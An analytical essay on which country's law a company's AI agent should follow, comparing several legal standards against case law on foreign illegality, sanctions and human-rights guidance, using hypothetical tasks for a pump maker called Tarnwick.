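Slavery is a hard test for premise 3, because hardly anyone defends it. In *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, Schwarz and Allain (2021) collected the constitutional, criminal and labour laws of all 193 UN member states. They found that 94 states (49%) appear to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade, and that 112 appear to have no criminal penalty for forced labour. No country still legally allows one person to own another, but a country can abolish ownership without making it a crime to treat someone as property.

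States that had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely to have passed such criminal laws, so treaties do less to make countries' laws alike than one might expect.

States whose criminal codes don't contain the word "slavery" usually prohibit it through other laws, so an agent that searched only for the word might wrongly conclude that nearly half the world permits it. Schwarz and Allain also found that 185 states have criminal laws against human trafficking, and ordinary laws against kidnapping and assault cover much of the rest. Their database records only whether a relevant provision exists, and they warn that language and access problems make such a collection difficult. But the eight states with no recorded trafficking law still matter under the world reading, because a gap in one state can defeat the standard even when 96% of states prohibit the conduct.

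Practically every country bans murder, theft and fraud, so the world reading does forbid something. This is the best objection to premise 3. But countries disagree about exactly what these crimes cover. Germany did not make insider dealing a crime until 1994, decades after American authorities began acting against it.

A government can also legalise wrongs against people it persecutes. O'Hara and Ribstein (1999), in *From Politics to Efficiency in Choice of Law*, mention a 1938 case in which a New York court applied Nazi Germany's racist laws to a contract dispute, despite the objection that they offended public policy. On the world reading, one such government's law would permit the same act for agents everywhere.

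So premise 3 fails for core crimes but holds for much of the regulation businesses face. The world reading would preserve part of what O'Keefe and co-authors want from law-following agents, since they care most about core criminal law. It fails for economic tasks, however, because Kolt and colleagues want law to set a minimum standard for an agent's behavior, and the world reading would set the minimum for each rule at the lowest level any government has chosen.

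### Making a country available

Premise 2 hardly matters on the world reading, because every country is available from the start. On the named-country reading, Tarnwick makes a country available by typing its name. Cost becomes an obstacle only if the developer requires a genuine link to the country.

Many links to a jurisdiction are easy to create. O'Hara and Ribstein's *The Law Market* (2009) describes a Californian who incorporates her shipping business in Delaware, registers the ships in Panama, hires staff from Hong Kong and keeps her earnings in a Cayman Islands trust. She does all this from California and may avoid much of its law. But if one of her ships leaks oil into the harbour at Long Beach, California can still make her pay for it. If she is a US citizen, the Cuba regulations also apply to her wherever she registers the ships.

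Laws based on effects are just as hard to escape. The EU and China, like the United States, apply their competition law to agreements made abroad that affect their own markets, according to *Throwback Thursday*, a retrospective on the *Hartford Fire* case by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on it. Tarnwick could escape Dutch competition law by giving up its Dutch customers, but the extra profit from fixing prices would come from those customers.

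Moving also costs money, and anti-avoidance rules may undo a move that exists only on paper. Some markets are too valuable to leave. O'Hara and Ribstein note that California and New York apply their own company law to some firms that are incorporated elsewhere but located mainly within their borders. They think only these two states do so because few others could risk driving firms away.

These are good objections to the idea that a firm can escape any law it dislikes, but the standard still fails. If Tarnwick names a country with no competition law, Dutch and EU law still apply to it, but the agent no longer checks them. The agent would approve an agreement that could get Tarnwick fined up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover.

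How much the named-country reading restricts the agent depends partly on how often the deployer can change the country it names. If Tarnwick can name a new country for each task, it can pick one that permits that task, and the agent ends up approving every task that at least one country permits. If Tarnwick instead has to name one country for all tasks and keep it for a year, the agent approves only what that country permits.

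O'Hara and Ribstein discuss a similar restriction for contracts, which they call bundling. Parties who must accept a country's entire law find it harder to pick out a single one-sided rule, but they may still choose a country for the one rule that matters most to them, such as having no cap on interest rates.

Bundling restrains agents less than it restrains parties to a contract. Those parties get the protections of the law they choose as well as its burdens, so a country with hardly any commercial law is a poor choice. An agent's refusal rule uses only a country's prohibitions, so Tarnwick would lose nothing by naming the country with the fewest. Its own patents and contracts would keep whatever protection they already had. The main restraint is that no country is the most lenient on everything.

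The named-country reading is therefore a real standard if the developer fixes the country, or if the deployer honestly names the one where it does business. But it hardly restrains a deployer that decides what it wants to do and then looks for a country whose law allows it.

### The most lenient law that already applies

When two countries' laws both apply to a firm, permission from one doesn't cancel a prohibition in the other. This is a problem for the applicable-law reading, even though that reading looks more responsible because the agent ignores countries that have nothing to do with the task.

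In *Hartford Fire*, the US Supreme Court let the American claims against London reinsurers proceed even though British law allowed their alleged agreement. *Throwback Thursday* describes a brief in which Canada had argued that when two countries' laws conflict, the country where the conduct takes place should always prevail. The Court did not adopt that rule, which would have let a firm rely on local permission. Even a firm that foreign law compelled to break US law has to show that it faced severe sanctions and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

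A firm under both Dutch and US law may do only what both countries permit, but under this reading the agent approves anything that either country permits. The reading still forbids whatever all the applicable laws forbid. Its fault is that when one applicable law forbids what another allows, the agent approves an act that is illegal for its deployer.

A least-restrictive standard doesn't even settle Task A, where some breach may be unavoidable, because it permits both selling and refusing. EU law allows the sale to Cuba, and US law allows Tarnwick to turn the order down because of the embargo.

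Tarnwick could also easily loosen the test. It has to cut its ties with a country to escape that country's strict law, but it only has to add a tie to a lenient country to satisfy the applicable-law reading. If Tarnwick signed the price agreement through a new subsidiary in a country without a competition law, Dutch law would still apply, but the agent would have one more country to consult. If the agent treated the lack of a law there as permission, it would go ahead.

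### The strictest law everywhere

The opposite standard, which might attract a cautious developer, allows an act only if every country in the world permits it.

An agent that obeyed every country's bans would probably have to refuse many harmless tasks. If each country has a 1% chance of banning some ordinary activity, independently of the others, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 193 countries bans it. Kuwait, for instance, bans making and selling alcohol. If the agent treated supplying a brewery as part of brewing, it could not sell a pump to a brewery in Belgium, where both the pump and the beer are legal.

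The strictest-law standard would also export repressive laws. In 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned what it called the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, and Russian courts have since punished people for displaying rainbow flags. An agent under this standard would refuse to design a Pride poster for Tarnwick's canteen in Rotterdam. One government could in effect censor every firm that used the agent, even in countries where that government has no authority.

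Kolt and colleagues argue that a well-aligned system should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they consider using international human rights as a check on national law. They also warn that an agent that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. A human rights check might allow the agent to design the poster, but it would not help the brewery, because buying a pump is not a human right.

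The strictest-law standard is sometimes impossible to meet. When one country orders a firm to keep a chat log and another requires the firm to delete it, neither act is legal in both countries, and doing nothing amounts to keeping the log.

It is much more reasonable to use a narrower version, under which the agent follows the strictest of the laws that apply. This usually means obeying all of them, as careful firms already try to do, and it excludes Kuwaiti and Russian law when a Dutch company sells a pump to a Belgian brewery. It still doesn't resolve cases where one law requires what another forbids. It also gives the most influence to governments that claim the widest reach for their laws, since an agent would have to follow a repressive law as soon as a government extended it to conduct abroad.

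### The case for choosing one's law

Some scholars think firms should have more freedom to choose their law. O'Hara and Ribstein make the strongest case, arguing that courts should enforce the law contracting parties choose, even if neither has any connection with the chosen place.

Their argument starts with bad laws. Small, well-organised groups can often get rules that benefit them at everyone else's expense. A licence for pump installers might protect homeowners from floods, or it might protect existing installers from competition, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Even a well-meant law may suit some people badly. Few people campaign against such laws, because campaigners spend their own time and money while everyone shares the benefit. Someone who leaves gets the benefit directly, and the threat of losing more people gives legislators a reason to improve the law.

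O'Hara and Ribstein express the trade-off in algebra. A law brings society benefits B and costs C. If people can leave, the costs fall by C(E) and the benefits fall by B(E). They call a choice-of-law rule efficient if the remaining benefits exceed the remaining costs, or B − B(E) > C − C(E). Here are two invented laws, with figures in millions of euros.

| Law | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
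| Licensing rule, firms cannot leave | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Licensing rule, firms can leave | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Safety rule, firms cannot leave | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| Safety rule, firms can leave | 6 | 1 | +5 |

Both laws satisfy the inequality once firms can leave, which means only that both are still worth having after some firms have gone. But leaving improves the result by €7 million under the licensing rule and worsens it by €10 million under the safety rule. The freedom to leave does good only if C(E) is larger than B(E), and O'Hara and Ribstein acknowledge that the tension between the two is hard to resolve without data on the law in question.

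Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which governments attract business with laws that favor the powerful side. *Legal Process for Fostering Innovation* gives the example of laws that suit expert and economically powerful manufacturers. O'Hara and Ribstein reply that parties can only swap one country's law for another's, and that the other country's legislators must answer to their own residents. They also cite studies suggesting that competition among American states for company registrations has improved company law. In *The Law Market*, they accept that shopping for law limits governments' ability to protect citizens from harm. In a later abstract, reprinted in Cuniberti's *O'Hara and Ribstein on Conflict Rules and Global Competition* (2011), they call choice among American states only a partial solution and say it could itself produce bad law.

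This argument supports letting Tarnwick and a customer put their contract under English law, and an agent should respect that choice when it works out what each side owes the other. The argument gives much less support to a least-restrictive standard, because O'Hara and Ribstein rely on both parties agreeing to the law, with disclosure rules to protect the weaker party. On the named-country reading, the deployer chooses alone, and the farmers who would pay more for their pumps have no say.

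Their proposal also has limits that rule out most of what a least-restrictive agent would do. Founders can use a company's charter to choose the law for its internal affairs and limited liability, but not for its other dealings with outsiders. Injuries between strangers usually fall under the law of the place where the wrongful conduct occurred. Most importantly, legislatures can override the parties' choice if they do so explicitly, and courts should then apply the statute even to conduct abroad. The Cuba regulations and the GDPR both explicitly apply abroad, so even under this very liberal scheme Tarnwick could not avoid either by choosing another law.

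The EU's internal market comes closest to a working version of "legal in one country is enough". In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, Germany had blocked a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less than the 25% alcohol that German law required. The Court of Justice held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should generally be allowed into the others. O'Hara and Ribstein also observe in *Rules and Institutions in Developing a Law Market* that some of the court's decisions let firms keep their home country's rules.

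But member states can still block a product for reasons such as public health or consumer protection. They also share many minimum standards and accept one court's rulings on the limits. The Netherlands has no comparable arrangement with Cuba, or with Singapore over customer records.

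## How courts and legislatures treat acts that are illegal only in another country

Courts generally leave each country to enforce its own criminal law. If Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary sells pumps to Cuba, a London judge will not fine it for breaking the US embargo. But the judge may have to decide whether Tarnwick can sue for the price, or whether a British bank can safely take the money, and the breach of US law can affect both decisions. The outcome depends on where the illegal act happens, what the parties intended and sometimes whether the act would also be a crime in the court's own country.

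### Contracts that break another country's law

In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), a seller in Dunkirk delivered tea to a buyer who planned to smuggle it into England. The seller knew about the plan but took no part in it. Lord Mansfield let him collect the price, because selling the tea in Dunkirk was legal. In *Waymell v Reed* (1794), a seller of French lace lost a similar claim because he had packed the lace to help the buyer smuggle it.

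*Ralli Bros* (1920) is the leading English case on contracts that require an act that is illegal in the country where it must be done. An English firm had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton, with half due on arrival. Spanish law capped the freight at 875 pesetas a ton, which was less than the agreed price. English law governed the contract and had no cap, but the Court of Appeal refused to make the firm pay the excess, because payment was due in Spain, where it was illegal.

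A contract governed by English law is normally enforceable even if another country forbids it. The exception from *Ralli Bros* applies only if performance necessarily requires an act in a country where that act is illegal. It doesn't apply merely because a party's home country bans the deal or a preparatory step is illegal somewhere. Judges applying Rome I can similarly give effect to mandatory rules of the country where the contract is to be performed.

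*Foster v Driscoll* (1929) added that a court will not enforce a deal whose real object is to break the law of a friendly country. During Prohibition, a British syndicate arranged to smuggle 7,500 cases of Scotch into the United States, but its members fell out. *An Illegal Adventure*, a press report of the appeal, records that Sir Harry Foster had obtained a declaration that his £5,500 bill of exchange was void. A majority of the Court of Appeal refused to enforce the deal because its real object was to break American law, even though the group might have found a legal way to sell the whisky.

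The House of Lords applied the same rule against a buyer in *Regazzoni v K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1957). An English company agreed to sell Indian jute bags to a buyer living in Switzerland, for delivery to a European port. The bags were really going to South Africa, and both sides knew that India banned such exports, according to Quimbee's *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd*. The seller backed out, and the buyer could not recover damages even though the contract's written terms looked harmless. In the Court of Appeal's *Regazzoni v KC Sethia* judgment, Lord Justice Denning had extended the rule to people who agree to procure or assist someone else's breach.

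Suppose Tarnwick's American parent sold pumps from a factory in Ohio to a distributor in Panama, and both knew the pumps were bound for Havana. The sale would closely resemble *Regazzoni*, because the goods would leave the United States in breach of US law. But in Task A the pumps leave from Rotterdam, so the sale need not involve any act in the United States, and an English court would have much less reason to refuse to enforce it.

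English judges also refuse to recognise some foreign laws at all. In *Oppenheimer v Cattermole* (1975), members of the House of Lords said that English courts should not recognise a Nazi decree that took citizenship and property from Jews. In 2002 the House of Lords disregarded an Iraqi decree that had transferred Kuwait's airliners to Iraq's state airline after the 1990 invasion.

### Foreign sanctions in English courts

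Most of the recent disputes about foreign illegality concern sanctions. UniCredit's London branch had confirmed letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay when it receives specified documents, for two Irish-based groups that leased aircraft to Russian airlines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the lessors demanded payment in dollars. The bank did not pay until it had licences to do so.

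In *Celestial v UniCredit* (2024), the bank argued that paying would have required an illegal act in the United States, because a dollar transfer had to pass through an American bank. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether that was true, but held that the bank could not rely on US law anyway because it had not made reasonable efforts to get a US licence. The bank's application had focused on receiving money from Sberbank, the sanctioned Russian bank that had issued the letters of credit, rather than on paying the lessors.

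The UK Supreme Court ended the case in March 2026 with *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Constitution Aircraft Leasing (Ireland) 3 Ltd* (2026), finding for the bank on UK sanctions alone and not dealing with US law. The court thought that the officials who grant licences should decide the exceptions to a broad ban, since a bank doesn't know the wider context. The lessors' lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, object in *UniCredit v Constitution and Celestial* that the two UK licences took six and seven months.

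A High Court judge went further on dollar payments in late 2025, in a case about $16.5 million that a London broker held for a sanctioned oil trader. The broker won on the terms of its contract. According to *High Court Finds UK Broker Did Not Breach Contract* (Malhotra, 2026), the judge added that *Ralli Bros* would have suspended any duty to pay, because the transfer would have gone through American banks. This part of the judgment does not bind other courts. The judge also thought that the UK's blocking statute does not stop a firm from obeying US law on conduct inside the United States, because the statute forbids obedience only where US law reaches outside the country.

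Whether Tarnwick gets paid could therefore depend on the currency of its invoice. If its agent chose English law and dollars for the Cuban contract, an English court could treat the buyer's debt as suspended even while the pumps were running in Havana. If the contract instead required payment in euros into a Rotterdam account, the buyer probably could not rely on *Ralli Bros* to withhold payment.

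The largest of these cases is the High Court's *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale S.A* (2025). A Russian company building a fertiliser plant demanded about €212 million from Société Générale and the Dutch bank ING under bonds governed by English law. It wanted to be paid in Moscow, but the judge held that the banks had to pay where the company had to make its demands, in Paris or Milan. French and Italian authorities had ruled the bonds frozen under EU sanctions, so payment was illegal in both places. The debt was only suspended, and the banks may have to pay if sanctions end reasonably soon.

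The judge would have refused to enforce the bonds on English public policy grounds even if payment had been due in Russia. Courts keep this ground for serious breaches of important foreign laws, and the judge gave weight to the shared aims of British and EU sanctions. *Foreign illegality and English courts*, a post on the blog Conflict of Laws, finds the earlier decisions behind this ground hard to reconcile with the narrow *Ralli Bros* rule. The public-policy argument would also be weaker for the US embargo on Cuba, which Britain opposes.

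EuroChem received permission to appeal in September 2025 (Beaver, 2025, *EuroChem Can Appeal €212M Bond Ruling Over EU Sanctions*), but no appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. In October a court in St Petersburg ordered both banks to stop litigating abroad against the Russian company. Disobeying would cost Société Générale €100 million and ING about €75 million, according to ПРАЙМ's *Суд изучит спор Societe Generale и "дочки" "Еврохима" об антиисковом запрете* (2026). A Russian appeal court will hear Société Générale's challenge on 17 December.

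### Crimes that depend on another country's law

Under the principle of dual criminality, a country acts on foreign conduct only if the conduct is a crime under both countries' laws. Extradition usually requires dual criminality. In 2008 the House of Lords held that Britain could not extradite Ian Norris, a British executive, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing alone was not a crime in Britain at the time. The United States later obtained his extradition on charges of obstructing justice.

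Britain's money-laundering law begins with only half of that test. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, money from abroad is criminal property if the conduct that produced it would have been a crime in some part of the UK, whether or not it was a crime where it happened. Banks pointed out that this could cover a Spanish bullfighter's wages, and in 2005 Parliament added an exception for conduct that was lawful where it took place. However, the government excluded most conduct that could bring more than twelve months in prison in the UK from the exception.

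| Source of the money | Crime where it happened? | Crime if done in the UK? | Can handling it be money laundering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brewing beer in Kuwait | Yes | No | No |
| Licensed sale of recreational cannabis in Canada | No | Yes, up to 14 years | Yes |
| An act with a UK maximum of six months, lawful where done | No | Yes | No |

The result for Task A depends on how one describes the act. Selling pumps to Cuba is legal in Britain, so a British bank that takes the payment would seem to be safe. But if the act is "exporting goods in breach of an embargo", Britain punishes that too. The first description is more natural, since Britain has no embargo on Cuba. An agent that checks whether an act "would be illegal here" could still get either answer, depending on how much of the foreign law it includes in the question.

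The US Lacey Act makes it a crime to import, buy or sell fish or wildlife that someone took, transported or sold in violation of any foreign law, even if the United States has no similar rule. Since 2008 it has also covered plants taken in breach of certain foreign laws, such as those restricting logging. The guitar maker Gibson agreed in 2012 to pay a $300,000 penalty over ebony from Madagascar. The most serious offence requires knowing that the goods were illegal, but a buyer who should have discovered this by taking due care can also be guilty of a lesser offence.

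Under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a company accused of bribing a foreign official has a defence if the payment was lawful under the written laws of the official's country. Local custom is not enough, and neither is the absence of a law against the payment. In *United States v. Kozeny* (2008), a defendant charged over the privatisation of Azerbaijan's oil company pointed out that Azerbaijan did not punish people who reported a bribe that officials had extorted. The court ruled that this exemption from punishment did not make the payment lawful.

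An agent under a least-restrictive standard could easily mistake such an exemption for permission.

### The rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 8.5, which binds lawyers once their state adopts it, is a choice-of-law rule for lawyers' professional conduct. In a court case, a lawyer follows the professional rules of the place where the court sits. For other work, the lawyer follows the rules of the place where the conduct occurs or, if the conduct has its "predominant effect" elsewhere, the rules of that place. A lawyer who follows the rules of the place where they reasonably expect the main effect is safe from discipline even if that prediction is wrong.

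The rule would work quite well for a contract that an American lawyer drafts in New Jersey for a factory in Rotterdam. It would be harder to apply to Task B, where one workflow affects plumbers across the Netherlands and a company in Singapore. It also selects only a code of professional conduct, not whether US or Dutch law governs what the client does.

Under Model Rule 1.2(d), a lawyer may not advise or assist a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may explain the legal consequences of any plan and help the client test what the law means. The rule does not specify whose criminal law counts, which became a practical problem when American states legalised cannabis while it remained a federal crime. Some state bars at first warned lawyers against helping cannabis businesses. In 2014, Colorado's supreme court allowed lawyers to help clients with conduct that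 state law permitted, as long as they also told the client about federal law.

Colorado's solution depends on a regulator, the state's court, that had decided which of two known laws its lawyers could help clients break. An AI developer could write a similar exception for Dutch companies' sales to Cuba, but unlike the court, it would have no public authority over the people affected.

A lawyer can't avoid the rule by not asking, because the ABA said in a 2020 opinion that a lawyer who knows facts suggesting a high probability of crime or fraud must inquire further. OpenAI's rule against asking users about their intent is nearly the opposite. The difference makes sense when a stranger asks a chatbot a question, but it is harder to defend when an agent has access to Tarnwick's order book, which may already contain the distributor's email about Havana.

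### Who says what foreign law is

English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, which each side normally proves with expert witnesses. If neither side raises it, the court usually applies English law by default. Wang and Suresh found that language models also have a default, assuming US rules when answering prompts written in English. A court's default is safer because either party can object to it, while an agent working alone may have nobody to correct it.

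American judges treat foreign law as a question of law and may use any relevant source, including their own research. This can go badly, as it did in *United States v. McNab* (2003), in which four people were convicted under the Lacey Act of importing or trading in spiny lobsters from Honduras. Some tails were shorter than a 5.5-inch Honduran minimum, some lobsters had carried eggs, and the exporters had shipped the catch in plastic bags without the processing that Honduran rules required. Three of the defendants received sentences of just over eight years.

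Honduran officials had told the Americans, and testified in court, that the rules were valid. After the convictions, a Honduran court declared the size limit void, and the Honduran government told the US appeals court that the other rules couldn't support the charges either. The appeals court upheld the convictions by two votes to one. It relied on Honduras's original position, reasoning that cases need some finality and that a well-connected defendant might otherwise get a foreign law annulled after a conviction. This reasoning protects trials from manipulation, but the decision left people in prison for breaking rules that Honduras no longer defended.

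In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the Chinese vitamin C case, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lower court's view that any reasonable account China gave of its own law was binding. The Court said judges should instead consider how clear, thorough and well supported a foreign government's statement is, who made it and why, how transparent the country's legal system is, and whether the statement matches what the government has said before. China had told the World Trade Organization years earlier that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports.

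Even authorities applying the same text can disagree. France and Italy treated the EuroChem bonds as frozen because of EU sanctions on the group's founder, Andrey Melnichenko. Belgium had concluded that EuroChem's Antwerp business was not covered by the sanctions, according to European Interest's *Top EU Court carves out EuroChem from Russia sanctions web*. Three months after the English judgment, the president of the EU's Court of Justice said in an order that Melnichenko's listing had not frozen the funds of the trust that ultimately owns EuroChem. The article's headline overstates the order, which only refused the trustee permission to join another case. In May 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in Italian cases about trusts that a freeze can extend to assets over which a sanctioned person has de facto power. An agent that looked up "the EU position" at different times could have reached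 different conclusions, each with an official source.

### What an agent can use, and what it can't

The place-of-performance test from *Ralli Bros* works well for AI agents. An agent can list the steps of a task, note the country where a person or company must carry out each one, and check whether the step is illegal there. This would catch a dollar payment that is illegal to route through New York, which checking only Dutch law would miss.

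The purpose test also applies to agents, and an agent may be better placed than a judge to apply it. In *Regazzoni*, the court needed evidence of what both sides knew about the jute. Tarnwick's agent may read a manager's message saying that the Panama order is "really for Havana" before it drafts anything. The old smuggling cases also suggest a distinction between supplying ordinary goods and arranging the deal to hide a breach. An agent that writes a false destination on an export form is much closer to the seller who packed the lace than to one who only supplied goods.

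A court's refusal to enforce a contract is a poor model for an agent's refusal to act, however. The court leaves the parties where they are, often with one keeping an undeserved benefit, and does not necessarily find that anyone committed a crime. The seller of the jute bags broke its promise and paid nothing. Courts accept such results to avoid lending their authority to the deal. An agent's refusal can stop a lawful sale before it happens, and the customer may go elsewhere and not come back, whereas a debt suspended under *Ralli Bros* can revive later.

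Judges also have far more time and information than an AI agent. The EuroChem trial lasted twelve days and took place nearly three years after the company demanded its money, and the judge still called the law on where banks must pay "not wholly satisfactory". An agent might have a few seconds and only its deployer's account, so it can't conduct the same inquiry.

People also have to act before anyone knows the final answer, and legislatures and courts often protect those who act on a reasonable belief. Rule 8.5 protects lawyers in this way. The UK money-laundering exception protects someone who reasonably believes that the conduct took place in a particular country, though the conduct must actually have been lawful there. The Supreme Court held in the UniCredit case that a firm that withholds payment in the reasonable belief that UK sanctions require it to has a defence even to a claim for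 the debt. RPC's *Financial Sanctions*, by the bank's lawyers, describes a 2026 appeal over a contract that released a party if performance would "expose" it to sanctions. A reasonable judgement that there was a real risk of sanctions was enough to meet that condition.

These protections have limits. The UK defence covers beliefs about UK sanctions but not American ones, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Celestial v UniCredit*. A belief is easier to defend with evidence of how someone reached it, so Tarnwick's agent should save the text of each foreign rule it relies on, the date it found the text and any answer from a local authority or lawyer. If Honduras or another country later changes its account of its own law, Tarnwick will need to show what that account was on the day the agent acted.

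## Which laws should count: the main standards compared

An agent that checks only the most permissive country's law refuses too little, and one that obeys every country in the world refuses too much. That leaves five more serious standards for an agent like Tarnwick's:

- Home law: the agent refuses an act if it is illegal in the country where the deployer has its central administration. It checks no other law.
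- Place of harm: the agent refuses an act if it is illegal in the country where the main harm would fall.
- Every applicable law: the agent refuses an act if any law that governs it forbids it. If obeying one of those laws would break another, the agent stops and asks a person.
- Human-rights minimum: the agent follows every applicable law, but also refuses to take part in a serious violation of a basic human right, even if a law orders it to.
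- Legitimacy: the agent follows every applicable law, but also questions or refuses acts that help someone gain or use power unfairly, secretly or without checks.

The human-rights and legitimacy standards never permit an act that an applicable law forbids, but they can require an agent to disobey a law that orders it to act.

### The dissident's purchase records

Task D tests that difference. In it, Tarnwick sets up a sales company in a country whose government jails its critics, and the company's agent keeps its customer records there. The interior ministry orders the company to hand over two years of purchases by a farmer who has organised peaceful protests against a dam. The order is valid under local law, no court can review it, and it forbids the company to tell her. The delivery addresses on her pump orders show which farms she works with, and the payments show who gives her money.

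The comparison also assumes some details about the other tasks. In Task A, the Dutch subsidiary runs the agent and has neither a US licence nor an EU authorisation. In Task B, nobody has yet signed the contract clauses that would make the transfer to Singapore lawful. In Task C, the agent would move the patents by contract while the engineers stay in Rotterdam, and Tarnwick would describe this truthfully in its tax returns.

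| Standard | A: pumps to Cuba | B: records to Singapore | C: patents on paper | D: dissident's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home law | Proceed | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed |
| Place of harm | Proceed | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed |
| Every applicable law | Ask | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed |
| Human-rights minimum | Ask | Refuse | Proceed | Refuse |
| Legitimacy | Ask | Refuse | Ask | Refuse |

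"Ask" means the agent stops before any step that is hard to undo and puts the question to someone with the authority to decide.

### Why the standards disagree

Under all five standards, the agent in Task B refuses until someone signs the clauses, because the sender and the plumbers are both in the Netherlands. The standards would differ if the Singapore company held the account and its agent fetched the records from the Dutch database. Under the home-law standard, that agent would check only Singapore's law and go ahead, although the Dutch subsidiary would still be breaking the GDPR.

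The home-law standard has the same weakness in Task A. An agent run by the Dutch subsidiary checks Dutch and EU law and sells the pumps, which exposes the American parent to penalties. An agent run by the parent checks US law and refuses the same order, which could put the subsidiary in breach of the EU regulation. The standard is simple, and a firm's real seat is fairly hard to move, but a corporate group with seats in several countries can choose which of its companies runs the agent.

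The place-of-harm standard suits cases like a flooded cellar but not an embargo. The Cuba regulations are meant to pressure a government, so breaking them injures nobody the agent could locate. If the pumps fail, the harm occurs in Cuba, where the law doesn't forbid the purchase, so the agent proceeds without looking at US law. An agent using this standard would miss most export controls for the same reason.

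In Task C, signing the contract breaks no law. An agent that checks every applicable law still does better than one that checks only Dutch law, because it also works out what Tarnwick owes in Singapore and the United States. Under the legitimacy standard, the agent asks a person because the contract may circumvent a limit in Dutch tax law. It does not refuse, since a modest tax saving gives nobody much power.

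In Task D, the local law is the company's home law, the law of the place of harm, and the only law that clearly applies. The place-of-harm standard usually protects victims, but here the government that makes the law is also the one likely to harm the farmer.

Two facts could change the answer under the every-applicable-law standard. If Tarnwick kept the records in Rotterdam, the GDPR would cover them and the ministry's order would not be enforceable there without an international agreement, so the agent would have to ask. Tarnwick can therefore protect its customers by storing as little as possible in the ministry's country. If the ministry were known to torture prisoners, the agent would also have to ask, since handing over the records might make Tarnwick an accomplice under another country's criminal law.

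An agent following either the human-rights or the legitimacy standard would refuse Task D, but for different reasons. The human-rights standard rules the task out because of what may happen to the farmer, and the legitimacy standard because the ministry is using a secret power that no court can check. In other cases the two standards give different answers. Buying Veldhoek's controller patents might give Tarnwick unfair control over its competitors without violating anyone's human rights, while a foundry that employs ten-year-olds violates their rights without gaining significant power.

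### What the UN and the OECD tell companies

The best-known guidance on conflicts between local law and human rights is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When requirements conflict, they should "seek ways to honour the principles" behind those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue. If local conditions make it impossible to respect human rights fully, a company should do so as far as it can and be able to show what it tried.

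The principles also cover, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law, plus the International Labour Organization's principles on rights at work. A developer that adopted this list would not have to write its own. In Task D, the rights at stake include privacy, liberty and free expression. The covenant on civil and political rights bars "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so an order can be valid under local law and still violate the right.

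The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises from the OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defer more to local law. These voluntary recommendations from governments to companies call obeying domestic law "the first obligation of enterprises". If domestic law conflicts with the guidelines, a company should follow the guidelines as far as it can without breaking that law. A commentary that the OECD (2023) put to ministers applies the same limit to respecting human rights.

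So the OECD text gives Tarnwick no support for defying a valid order. The UN text is less clear, because under it companies should both obey the law and respect human rights, but it gives no guidance for when they can't do both. Reuters Events gives the example of a telecoms company that receives a government request authorised by domestic law. Bersagel (2011), in *Meeting the Responsibility to Respect in Situations of Conflicting Legal Requirements*, also accepts that local law can prevent a company from meeting its human-rights responsibilities. A working group of the UN's corporate responsibility programme endorsed that guidance.

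Companies have options between full compliance and defiance. Research by BIICL, a London institute for international law, found that some comply only in part, refer the decision to a higher level of the company or challenge the law in court. Tarnwick could ask the ministry for the order's legal basis in writing and, if the order's wording allows, hand over invoices without the delivery addresses.

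An agent that refuses in Task D goes further than the OECD would have a company go. The best defence of this is that the agent's refusal does not commit the company to refusing. The order binds the company, and a director can still export the file by hand before the deadline, so a person has to make the decision and answer for it. This does little to help a clerk who has a police officer at her desk, so the agent has to alert senior management at once.

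The UN principles also give the developer a role. If a company's product is linked to an abuse through a customer, the company should use any leverage it has over that customer, and consider ending the relationship if it has none. A developer has leverage because it decides what its model will do by default.

For ordinary commerce, the OECD guidelines come closest to the every-applicable-law standard. They tell companies to comply with national rules on data protection and export controls, and to take account of competition law in every country where their conduct may have anti-competitive effects. On tax they go further, asking companies to follow "both the letter and spirit" of the law in the countries where they operate. Companies must therefore work out what the legislature intended, but they need not pay more than the law requires under that reading. The paper version of Task C would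 probably fail that test, since Dutch law is meant to tax profits from work done in Rotterdam.

The guidelines are less helpful for Task A. The OECD encourages governments that impose conflicting requirements to cooperate in good faith. The United States and the EU have disagreed over the Cuba embargo since 1996.

### Donaldson's test for home and host norms

Business ethicists worked on this problem for decades before AI agents existed. Donaldson (1985), in *Multinational decision-making*, proposed an "ethical algorithm" for a manager whose host country allows something the home country considers wrong. The manager first asks why the host country allows it.

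If the host country permits a practice because of its lower level of economic development, the practice is acceptable only if people in the home country would accept it at a similar level of development. Suppose Tarnwick's agent buys castings from a foundry in a poor country with looser pollution limits than the Netherlands. The agent would have to determine whether the Dutch would accept those limits if they were equally poor.

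If the reason has nothing to do with development, the practice must pass two tests. Doing business successfully in the host country must be impossible without it, and it must not clearly violate a basic right. Donaldson later listed ten such rights, including free speech, property, and minimum levels of education and subsistence (Donaldson 1989, *Moral Minimums for Multinationals*).

Under the test, Tarnwick should clearly refuse to hand over the records in Task D, even if that means leaving the country. Repression is not a result of poverty, and handing over the records would probably violate the farmer's right to free speech. Under the OECD guidelines, Tarnwick should leave only if it has no other way to respect her rights without breaking local law.

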